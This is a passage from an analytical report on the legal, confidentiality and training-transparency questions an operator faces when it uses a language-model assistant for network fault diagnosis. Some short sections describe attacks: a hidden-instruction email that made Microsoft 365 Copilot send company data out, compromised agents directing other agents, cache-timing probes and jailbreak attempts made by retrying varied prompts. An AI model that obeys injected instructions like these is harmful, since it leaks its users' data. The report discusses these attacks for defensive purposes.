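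After a significant incident, NIS2 also requires an operator to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, normally, a final report within a month. An operator whose assistant contributed to an outage would need the relevant prompts and outputs within days, so a support contract that promises logs in two weeks would be of little use.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify countries and suppliers that pose a security risk and restrict their products in critical sectors, with a compulsory phase-out in mobile networks. The restrictions could cover open-weight models if the final law treated a model as a component of the network. In the same week the Commission presented a Digital Networks Act, a broad reform of telecom regulation. Neither proposal binds operators unless the Parliament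 and the member states' governments adopt it, but an operator choosing a model now has reason to make it replaceable, particularly if the developer is in a country the EU might identify as a security risk.

In the United Kingdom, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires operators to identify, reduce and prepare for security compromises. The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 set out specific measures, and a code of practice issued in December 2022 gives detailed guidance. The code is not binding in itself, but the regulator, Ofcom, can require operators to explain why they have not followed it.

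Regulation 5 is one of two British regulations that directly affect where a model can run. It covers tools that monitor or analyse a network in real time, or that analyse the content of communications. Operators must not keep these tools on equipment in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or leave them accessible from those countries. If they keep the tools anywhere else outside the UK, they must assess and reduce the risk. An assistant that reads live alarms and logs is probably such a tool. The operator could not rent a model on a server in China for it, but the regulation does not stop the operator from downloading a Chinese open-weight model and running it in Manchester, because the rule restricts where the tool is kept and where it can be accessed from.

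Regulation 3 requires operators to be able to run their networks, if necessary, without relying on people, equipment or stored data outside the UK. This doesn't rule out everyday use of a model hosted in Ireland or Virginia, but engineers must be able to diagnose faults without it, either with a model in the UK or with the methods they used before. An operator that cut its diagnostic staff because a foreign-hosted assistant had taken over their work could struggle to meet this requirement.

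The regulations also require operators to manage the risks from outside suppliers, including through their contracts. Separately, the government can restrict a particular supplier's products by issuing a "designated vendor direction", as it did for Huawei's equipment in 2022.

### Customer data and grid information in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI in telecom networks, but Section 222 of the Communications Act has for decades protected "customer proprietary network information", which includes the destination, location, timing and amount of a customer's calls. A carrier may use this information, or give others access to it, to provide the service it came from. That clearly includes diagnosing a fault in the customer's own service. The carrier would need customers' consent to let a developer use the same records to train a model for the developer's other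 clients.

The Federal Communications Commission's rules require carriers to take reasonable measures against unauthorised access to customer records, but the law doesn't require them to keep those records on their own machines. The Communications Act treats the acts of a carrier's agents as the carrier's own, so a carrier that sends customer records to a hosted model remains answerable for the host's mistakes.

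Electricity companies have more detailed rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover information that an attacker could use to reach or disrupt grid control systems. Versions of the CIP standards that took effect on 1 January 2024 made it easier to keep this information with cloud companies. They focus on "provisioned access", which is when someone has been given the ability both to obtain the information and to use it. Under CIP-004-7, a power company must authorise each person's access according to need, check it at least every 15 months, and, when someone leaves, remove it by the end of the next day.

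A company hosting a language model usually has this kind of access because it has to decrypt each prompt, unlike a cloud company that stores encrypted files without the key. The power company then has to show which of the host's staff could read the prompts, or use confidential computing to argue that none of them can. Running the model locally makes the list of people with access shorter and easier to check, although it still includes any outside contractor with a login. Telecom operators do not have to follow these standards, but the distinction between holding data and being able to use it is useful for them too.

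### Official advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partner agencies from countries including the UK, Germany and Canada. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as valves, breakers and pumps. This includes the controls for a telecom network's power supplies and cooling, but much of the network falls outside the definition.

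The guidance is voluntary and does not recommend open models over closed ones. It recommends sending data out of the control system to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to the system, and keeping a person responsible for decisions. It strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions in these environments. It also tells operators to find out from suppliers how they use the operator's data and where they store it. A hosted model can meet all of these recommendations if it only receives copies of the data and returns text.

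### The assistant that advises and the assistant that acts

We can apply the same rules to two versions of the fault-diagnosis assistant, one that only proposes a remedy and one that changes the configuration itself.

| Rules | It only advises | It changes configurations itself |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (high-risk duties from 2 December 2027) | Probably not high-risk in telecoms; less certain in electricity | Open to argument, because a failure could cut off emergency calls |
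| **GDPR and ePrivacy** | Host under contract; traffic data only as needed for the fault | The same |
| **NIS2** | Host assessed as a supplier | A bad change can also cause a reportable incident |
| **UK security rules** | Limits on where the tool runs; a fallback in the UK | A bad change can itself be a security compromise |
| **US customer information law** | Use allowed to provide the service | The same |
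| **NERC CIP** (electricity only) | Controls on who can read grid information | The system may itself become a protected grid asset |

The privacy rows are the same because privacy laws regulate what goes into the prompt. The security rules change because the assistant that takes actions can cause harm without an attacker. British law, for example, counts anything that damages a network's availability or performance as a security compromise. That includes a model misreading an alarm and switching off a healthy link, whether the model runs on the operator's own hardware or on a rented server.

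The AI Act is the hardest of these laws to apply. The Commission excludes several tools from the high-risk category because they do not act. Software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while software that analyses road traffic without triggering changes is not. The grid warning tool is excluded partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning does not cover an assistant with write access to routers. However, the Commission's draft also requires a high-risk tool to have a direct role in protecting physical integrity. In discussing a traffic tool, the Commission writes that affecting the availability of a service is not in itself a cause of harm.

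SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can also fall into the category because of the consequences of its failure, and the amended definition keeps this criterion. Because a network outage can block emergency calls, a regulator could reasonably say that software able to cause one endangers people's health. The draft also takes into account backup systems that would prevent the harm, so an operator would have a better case for staying out of the category if separate software checked every change and automatically reversed it when calls began to fail.

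In electricity, the CIP standards cover a device if its failure or misuse would harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. An assistant that changes settings in a control centre could easily meet that test, and the controls would then apply to the machines running the model as well as to the information it reads. The controls depend on the power company being able to identify and secure each machine, which is very hard to do on a public cloud, so the law comes nearest to requiring local deployment here. It still does not require published weights, because the company could run a closed model on an isolated server as long as it could control the model's updates.

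## Confidentiality: what leaves the operator and what stays

Information is confidential if only the people its owner has authorised can read it. For the fault-diagnosis assistant, confidentiality depends on which machines hold a readable copy of each prompt, how long they keep it and who can access it. A local model does better than a hosted one on only some of these points.

### One incident on a hosted model

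Suppose a base station stops responding, and the assistant's software assembles a prompt that includes four customer tickets, one from a woman whose emergency pendant uses the mobile network. At this point the data are still inside the company, where the engineers on duty and the software's administrators can read them.

Retrieval may already have copied an operator's documents elsewhere, because many retrieval programs keep them in a vector store, a database that represents each passage as a list of numbers so that a search can find passages with similar meanings. Bose and Adyapak warn that anyone who can open such a store can leak telecom data. An operator can also rent the vector store, but OpenAI does not offer zero retention for the ones it hosts. Under zero retention, the developer keeps no copy of a customer's content, whereas OpenAI holds the contents of a vector store until 30 days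 after the customer deletes them. An operator that negotiates zero retention for its prompts could therefore still have years of incident reports stored by OpenAI.

Next, the software encrypts the prompt and sends it. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* specifies version 1.2 or later of TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS protects the prompt only until it is decrypted. For requests to OpenAI's American and European addresses, a Cloudflare service decrypts the traffic in the chosen region, so a second company handles the text before it reaches the model.

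Choosing a region for data storage also does not guarantee that the model runs there. OpenAI stores data in ten regions but guarantees that the model will run in the chosen region for only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a British operator selects the United Kingdom, OpenAI stores its data there but may process its prompts abroad.

While the model runs, the prompt is readable in the machine's memory, because computing on encrypted text is far too slow for large models. Access controls and the contract normally stop the host's administrators from copying the prompt, and confidential computing adds a technical barrier.

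The host may then cache the prompt. The model processes the prompt before it writes anything, and the host can store the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This suits the assistant, whose instructions never change, but the cache can also cover the alarms and tickets that follow them. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes an earlier attack by Zheng and colleagues on caches that several customers share. The attacker sends guesses at someone else's prompt and times the replies, and a fast reply suggests that the guess matches something in the cache. Google prevents this by never serving one customer project's cache to another.

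The engineer has the answer within a minute or so, but the host may keep the prompt for much longer.

### What developers keep, and for how long

The big developers publish their terms for business customers. Anthropic's main document is *API and data retention*, and Google Cloud's is *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
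| **Training on prompts** | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Only with permission or on instruction |
| **Logs** | Up to 30 days, to detect abuse | At least 30 days for the newest models | May log prompts to detect abuse |
| **Cache** | Up to 24 hours, encrypted | In memory, for a set lifetime | Up to 24 hours, in memory and for some models on disk |
| **Zero retention** | With approval | With approval, but not normally for the newest models | Customer must switch off or avoid each feature that stores data |
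| **Exceptions** | Legal duties; images of suspected child abuse | Legal duties; flagged content for up to two years | Search queries for 3 days and map queries for 30, if the customer uses those features |

All three promise not to train on business data without the customer's agreement, so these terms give an operator little reason to fear that its fault records will turn up in the next public model. The storage rules are less clear. For older models, *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not keep prompts and answers by default, while Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that the company normally deletes data within 30 days. An operator should get the rule that applies to it written into its contract.

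The exception for flagged content could affect telecom operators more than most customers. Their security logs record real attacks, including the commands that intruders typed. An automated filter for cyberattacks might flag a prompt full of such commands, and Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years even under a zero-retention agreement.

Terms can also change with each new model. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, on every cloud that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt to find one that gets through. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged content, and a tamper-proof log records each access. *Covered Models* lists Fable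 5.2 among the models under this rule.

Many business customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, names Microsoft among the companies that restricted their internal use of the models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented a different approach in August, called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for patterns of misuse in content that stays on the customer's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two policies. OpenAI still reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice.

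In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design, developed with more than 100 companies in telecoms and other industries. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported its public beta in November. Prompts and answers go into the customer's cloud storage under the customer's keys, where automated systems search them for misuse. Alerts go to the customer and contain no prompts or answers. Until the system is ready for everyone, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with zero retention, but it can withdraw this option.

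Under these arrangements, the developer's staff no longer read the prompts, but the developer's or cloud company's software still processes them, once to answer and again to check for misuse. The customer also has to protect a store of sensitive text. In 2024, thieves logged in to AT&T's own account with a cloud data company and copied the call and text records of nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers.

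### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Many hosted models stream their answers, sending each word or two as soon as it is produced. Because TLS adds a fixed number of bytes to each piece, the size of an encrypted packet shows how much text is inside. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the subject of a conversation.

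Researchers chose one sensitive question, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of it with the help of a language model. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 hosted models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the packets that came back. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the sensitive subject from packet sizes and timings, and tested them on 20 versions of the question left out of the training.

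Their main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, with recall, the share of such conversations that the classifier finds. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

A real eavesdropper would have to find a few sensitive conversations among many ordinary ones. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a ratio of one sensitive conversation in 10,000 and found that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of the sensitive conversations with no false alarms.

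The projection extrapolates far beyond the test. For several models, the precision when the classifier catches half of the target conversations is 10.5%, which is what one false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary questions would produce. The test set was probably that size, since 2,340 is a fifth of the Quora questions. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in a thousand would still have about a 10% chance of raising no false alarms in such a test. In real traffic, it would raise ten false alarms for every 10,000 conversations, and if it caught a fifth of the sensitive ones, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. They also found that accuracy rose as they gave the classifiers more data, so a patient attacker could do better than they did.

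They tested three defences, and none of them removed the leak:

- Adding random text to each piece, which OpenAI and Microsoft now do, lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models, but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still scored 94.8%.
- Mixing in fake packets lowered the scores by varying amounts and doubled or tripled the traffic.

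The fault-diagnosis assistant is easier to protect, because an engineer does not need to see a proposal appear word by word. If the host sends each answer in one piece, an eavesdropper learns only its total length and how long it took. The eavesdropper could still count requests, and a jump from 14 a minute to several hundred would reveal network trouble, perhaps before the operator announced it. An operator can hide this by sending dummy requests at a steady rate, which costs money, or by using a private line to the host. Customer-service chats are more exposed, because customers expect to see answers appear as the model writes them.

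### Whether a contract is enough

A court can override a developer's contractual commitments. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that its models reproduced the newspaper's articles. The order covered answers served to paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days (Willison, 2025, *5th June 2025*).

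OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the preservation order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero retention, for whom OpenAI had no logs to keep. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to store the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains, most of them small news sites.

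If the fault-diagnosis assistant had run on OpenAI's ordinary API that year, OpenAI would normally have held logs of the assistant's last 600,000 incidents. By late September it would have held logs of about 3.3 million, because the order covered new logs as well as the 30 days of logs that existed when it began. This would not have broken the contract, since OpenAI's terms allow longer storage when the law requires it.

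In November 2025, the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a different set of chats, a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. These were consumers' conversations, so the order did not directly affect business customers. The court was still issuing rulings in the case in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

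Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. Congress passed the Act after a dispute over whether prosecutors could use a warrant to make Microsoft hand over emails stored in Ireland. American courts can therefore reach a non-US operator's data in a European data centre if an American company controls them.

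The Act has limits. Prosecutors still need a warrant to obtain the content of communications. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order that would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data. It applies to data the provider has, so a host that deletes each prompt after answering it has very little to hand over, and intercepting prompts as they arrive would require a different and more demanding kind of order. The GDPR does not accept a foreign court's order as sufficient grounds for sending personal data abroad, so a provider can face conflicting duties under American and European law.

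In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded. He was being asked about data that public bodies store with Microsoft, which is a harder case for confidentiality than prompts that are deleted after a few seconds.

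Willing argues that buyers should consider zero retention separately from sovereignty, meaning control over which country's law applies to the data. A host that deletes every prompt may still keep account details, usage figures and safety alerts under its own country's law.

A zero-retention contract with a reputable host is probably enough to protect most of the operator's data. The parties with the most to gain from one customer's trouble ticket, for example, are unlikely to go through an American court to get it. Network topology needs more protection because a map of a country's network is very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Such a service can use secret legal powers or break into the host, and a contract can't ensure that the operator finds out.

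### The limits of confidential computing

Confidential computing replaces some of the trust an operator places in its host with a technical barrier. In 2024 tests on NVIDIA H100 chips, it slowed typical queries by less than 7% on average. The barrier is stronger against remote intruders and curious administrators than against someone who can physically open the server.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device built for less than $1,000 between the processor and the memory modules of current Intel and AMD servers and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, which allowed the researchers to recover the secret keys used to sign reports about the processor's state. An attacker with those keys can run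 unprotected software and convince the customer that it is protected, even when the model runs on NVIDIA's confidential-computing chips. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the threats their products defend against. But a host always has physical access to its own machines, so the customer still relies on the host's physical security.

The processor's statement also identifies the software without describing what it does. If the software logs prompts outside the protected area, they will leak even though the statement is valid. With an open-weight model and published server software, the operator's engineers can read the code, build it themselves and check that the result matches the statement, whereas with a closed system they have to trust the developer or an auditor. This is one of the few ways in which publication itself, rather than running the model locally, improves confidentiality.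 In either case, an eavesdropper can study the size and timing of the traffic.

### What local running leaves unsolved

Running a model locally removes the operator's exposure to an outside host, its logs and the courts with power over it. The operator's own staff, systems and mistakes can still expose data, as has happened at US carriers. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several American carriers, taken call records and reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In 2015, AT&T paid $25 million to settle a case in which call-centre employees had looked up about 280,000 customers' details without authorisation, in many cases to pass them on to people dealing in stolen phones.

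Logs add to the confidentiality risk. At about 56,000 characters an incident, a year of the assistant's prompts and answers comes to roughly 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk. The operator has to keep some of these logs for investigations, but it could store full prompts for a few weeks, keep only disputed cases for longer, and give the keys to a team that doesn't run the model. An operator that uses a hosted service with zero retention has the same choice, because it can still keep its own copies of what it sends.

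Connected tools can undo the confidentiality benefit of running a model locally. If a local model searches the web for an error message, the search company learns which device and software version is failing. Many tools connect to models through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude third-party tools from their data-retention promises. A tool that sends data outside is just as risky when the model runs on the operator's own hardware.

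Someone can also plant instructions in text that the model reads. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, in which a single email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send out company data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Anyone can open a customer ticket, and the fault-diagnosis assistant reads it in the same prompt as the network's settings. Bose and Adyapak add that one compromised agent can direct others to fetch sensitive logs. As long as the assistant only returns plain text to an engineer, with no web access and no links or images that load automatically, there is no obvious way for a malicious ticket to get data out.

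### Whether a fine-tuned model remembers its data

Fine-tuning a model on fault records can cause it to memorise parts of them. This matters most when the model's users are not authorised to see all the records it was trained on, or when someone steals the weights and can query the model as often as they like.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) measured extraction by giving models the opening of a passage from their training data and checking whether they continued it word for word. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, longer openings extracted more, and models were more likely to repeat passages that occurred many times in the data. Network data are repetitive, because the same configuration file, including any password left in it, can appear in hundreds of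 incidents. An operator should remove duplicates and passwords from its data before training a model on them.

Another method uses planted secrets, called canaries. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues put random numbers into training text and measured how strongly the trained model preferred the true number to all the others it might have been:

exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(number of possible secrets) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank of the true secret)

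Suppose the operator plants the sentence "the door code for site 4417 is" followed by a random eight-digit number in the fine-tuning data, and has the fine-tuned model rank all 100 million possible codes by probability. If the true code comes first, the exposure is 26.6, the maximum, and the model has memorised it. If it comes in the middle of the list, the exposure is 1, which is typical of a model that has learned nothing about the code. The test requires the model's probability for each code. Anyone with the weights can calculate these probabilities, but a hosted service may show them for only a few likely words, or not at all.

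Retrieval often avoids the problem of training a model on confidential records. If the records stay in a database, the operator can check each engineer's permissions before a record goes into a prompt. It can also delete a record when it has to, which it cannot easily do once the record has been trained into a model's weights.

### Differential privacy and redaction

Differential privacy limits memorisation with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible resulting models,

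Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one training record can change the probability of getting any particular model, which limits what anyone can learn about that record from the model. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 1, the probability can change by a factor of at most about 2.7, while at ε = 6.7 the factor is about 800. The term δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions to this limit. To provide the guarantee, the training program restricts how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise to every update.

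The noise makes the model less accurate. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu et al., 2021) describes a model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 90.2% without privacy and 87.8% at ε = 6.7. If the assistant lost the same 2.4 points, it would get 480 more diagnoses wrong each day. Training a whole model this way reduces its ability much more. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, which it had trained from the start at ε = 2, and said its ability was comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

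A weak differential privacy guarantee can still work well in practice. *The Secret Sharer* reports that even an ε so large that it guaranteed almost nothing removed nearly all memorisation of planted numbers. Protection also depends on what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single tickets, a customer who has sent thirty gets much less protection, so an operator should treat everything about one subscriber as a single record and accept the extra noise.

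Redaction removes or replaces identifying details before they reach the model. Unlike differential privacy in training, it protects prompts as well as training data. The assistant's software could replace each phone number with a label such as "customer 1", keep the list matching labels to numbers on the operator's own machines, and put the real numbers back into the answer. This should barely reduce accuracy, because a diagnosis rarely depends on a phone number. The software could replace site names in the same way. Times and connections are harder to redact without losing accuracy. Rounding times to the hour, for example, would protect customers but ruin many diagnoses, because the order of alarms, sometimes only seconds apart, often points to the cause.

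Redaction software also misses personal details, especially in free text, where a customer may mention a neighbour or a clinic. If each prompt contained ten personal details and the software caught 99% of them, about 2,000 a day would still get through. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas et al., 2023) found that sentence-level differential privacy still let about 3% of personal details leak from trained models. Redaction and differential privacy prevent different leaks, so an operator that fine-tunes on customer data has reason to use both.

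### Assurance and openness

John Mao of Vast Data told Fierce Network that companies care less about open weights than about assurance that nobody is using their data without their knowledge. Kevin Cochrane of the cloud company Vultr predicted that companies would run about 20% of their AI work, the part that touches their most confidential data, on open models on infrastructure they control, and the other 80% on services from the leading developers. Both men sell infrastructure to companies that use AI, and neither cited a survey.

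The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule supports Mao. Customers objected to the storage of their data and to who could read it, and the developers responded by changing those terms. Little of the dispute concerned published weights. But assurance can mean either a promise or something the operator can check for itself, and the more damage a leak could do, the more the operator needs to be able to check. It can send redacted tickets to a hosted model and keep prompts that contain network topology on its own machines.

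The last column of the table assumes a local model with no connection to its developer, which can be open-weight or closed.

| Threat | Hosted, with zero retention | Hosted, with confidential computing | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Host's staff read prompts** | Contract and access controls forbid it | Processor blocks it unless someone tampers with the hardware | No outside host, but the operator's administrators can read them |
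| **Developer trains on prompts** | Contract forbids it | Blocked if the verified software keeps nothing | Developer never receives them |
| **Court or government orders the host to hand over data** | Little to hand over except flagged content and account records | The same, if the software keeps nothing | Only orders addressed to the operator itself |
| **Eavesdropper studies the traffic** | Possible; complete answers and a private line reduce it | The same | Only from inside the operator's network |
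| **Another customer probes the cache** | Depends on how the host separates customers | The same | No other customers |
| **Intruder or employee copies the operator's logs** | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| **Fine-tuned model repeats its training data** | Possible, and the developer may hold the training files | Possible | Possible, and a thief with the weights can test it without limit |
| **Connected tool sends data out** | Possible | Possible | Possible unless the system has no outside connection |

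## What is known about how a model was trained

An operator can control what it sends to a model, but not what the developer trained it on. Knowing the training data's cut-off date and sources would help an operator choose a model for its fault-diagnosis assistant. The cut-off date is when the developer stopped collecting data. If a model's data end in January 2025, they contain nothing about router software released that summer, so the operator has to supply the release notes through retrieval. A list of sources helps because a model that learned from 3GPP specifications and equipment manuals needs less added material than one that learned mostly from general web pages. The list also helps the operator judge whether a stranger could have planted text that makes the model misbehave when it receives a certain signal.

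Personal data in the training text can resurface in a model's answers, so an operator that doesn't know what the text contained may let engineers use the model but keep it away from customers. If the developer used copyrighted text without permission, rights holders may sue, and a buyer may want a contract that makes the developer pay for claims against the buyer. Developers also tune a model after the main training, using example answers and ratings. This tuning affects whether the model expresses uncertainty or gives a confident guess, so knowing how it was done helps an operator decide what to test.

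The operator would also like to know whether the training data included the test questions on which the developer reports its scores, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a 1,000-question test, but has memorised the answers to 200 of them. It gets those 200 right and 480 of the other 800, scoring 68%. A rival that solves 65% without having seen any of the questions looks worse, although it would do better on the operator's own faults.

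### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure companies' disclosure since 2023. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 items, such as the sources of licensed data and the computation used in training. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the information on the other six with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand.

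The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition. The drop overstates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers rewrote many items and made the requirements for several stricter. Companies that write their own reports also score higher. Mistral wrote one in 2024 but not in 2025, and lost 37 points. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but no longer does.

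Five of the 13 companies publish the weights of their main model. They average about 50 points, against about 35 for the other eight, but IBM, with 95, and AI21 Labs, with 66, account for the whole lead. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open developers, average 30, below the closed developers' average. Some of the open developers' points come automatically, since anyone who downloads a model can see its size and architecture. Google, OpenAI and four others earned no points for basic information about the model.

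Selling to businesses seems to predict transparency better than publishing weights does. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and Writer's model is closed. Only thirteen companies were scored, too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense if business customers ask for documentation before they sign a contract. Even so, training data remain among the least documented subjects, and no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests whose results it reports.

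### What the EU's training summaries contain

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the training summaries that the AI Act requires for both open and closed models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, and could find only five summaries in January 2026. By December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80. It also listed 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have a summary but for which the lab could find none. The 46 include GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2, despite IBM's record score in the index.

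Developers describe their training data on a form provided by the European Commission, and nobody audits their answers. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares eleven summaries and finds that the form's size bands no longer distinguish models. For example, SmolLM3, a small model with three billion weights, is in the same top band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Developers also tick which kinds of source they used without reporting how much of each they used.

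Three summaries from the summer of 2026 cover models that differ in openness. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a closed model, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the open-weight Gemma 4, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the fully open Apertus 1.5.

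| | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Gemma 4 (open-weight) | Apertus 1.5 (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public datasets named** | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | None | All the large ones, with a link to a full list |
| **Latest data** | Some from as late as August 2026 | January 2025 | April 2026 |
| **Personal data** | Filters reduce it | Not mentioned | Filters remove it from text |
| **Copyright** | Respects websites' opt-outs; some data from partners | Respects websites' opt-outs | Openly licensed data; applies opt-outs to older pages too |
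| **Data from users** | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT | Yes, from products such as Gemini Apps | No |
| **AI-generated data** | From GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and unnamed models | From Gemini 3 and unnamed models | Yes, source not given |

An operator can't tell from the first two summaries whether the model learned from any telecom specifications. OpenAI mentions technical documentation but doesn't list any, or say which dated versions of Common Crawl it used. With Apertus, the operator can download the datasets and search them. The Apertus summary also has gaps, since the Swiss team ticked the box for using web crawlers but left out the details.

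Even a stated training cut-off can be misleading. Google gives January 2025 as Gemma 4's cut-off, but it also trained the model on text generated by Gemini 3, which came out in November 2025. Gemma 4 may therefore have learned some later facts, though an operator cannot tell which.

The grades give open-weight models no clear advantage. Gemma 4 has a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, the same grades as the closed Gemini 3 Pro, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ for both. The best grades go mostly to fully open models. A summary can also get a middling grade when one of its sections is almost empty. The AI Accountability Lab's August assessment, *Gemma 4* (2026), gave Google's summary 59.5% for transparency overall but only 6.9% for the section on public datasets, because Google earned points for consistency and for completing other parts of the form. The lab also judges usefulness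 mainly from the viewpoint of people whose work or data a developer may have used, so an operator should read the summary itself.

### Why weights don't reveal the data

Each batch of training text adjusts the same weights as the batches before it, so a model doesn't store documents separately. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that nothing in the finished weights links back to the text that shaped them.

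A model's weights are too small to hold a full copy of its training data. Hohensinner and colleagues put FineWeb, a large collection of web text, at up to 15 trillion tokens, or 44 terabytes. The first Apertus model was trained on about as many tokens. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, less than a three-hundredth of FineWeb's size. Models memorise some passages, so someone with the weights can test whether a suspect passage comes back word for word. If it doesn't, the passage may still have been in the training data, and no test produces a full list of that data.

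When a model is trained on another model's output, uncertainty about its training data extends to the other model's data. An operator that downloads Gemma 4 would also need to know what Gemini 3 was trained on.

Publishing training data also carries different risks for a developer than publishing weights. The data would show competitors how to build a similar model and give rights holders evidence for lawsuits. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books cost it $1.5 billion. Open-weight developers have the same reasons as closed ones to withhold their data. In slides about Apertus, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) says Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama publish weights but not training data. CSCS helped build Apertus and has an interest in making this contrast, but the index's low scores for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta support its claim.

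### OLMo 3 and Apertus

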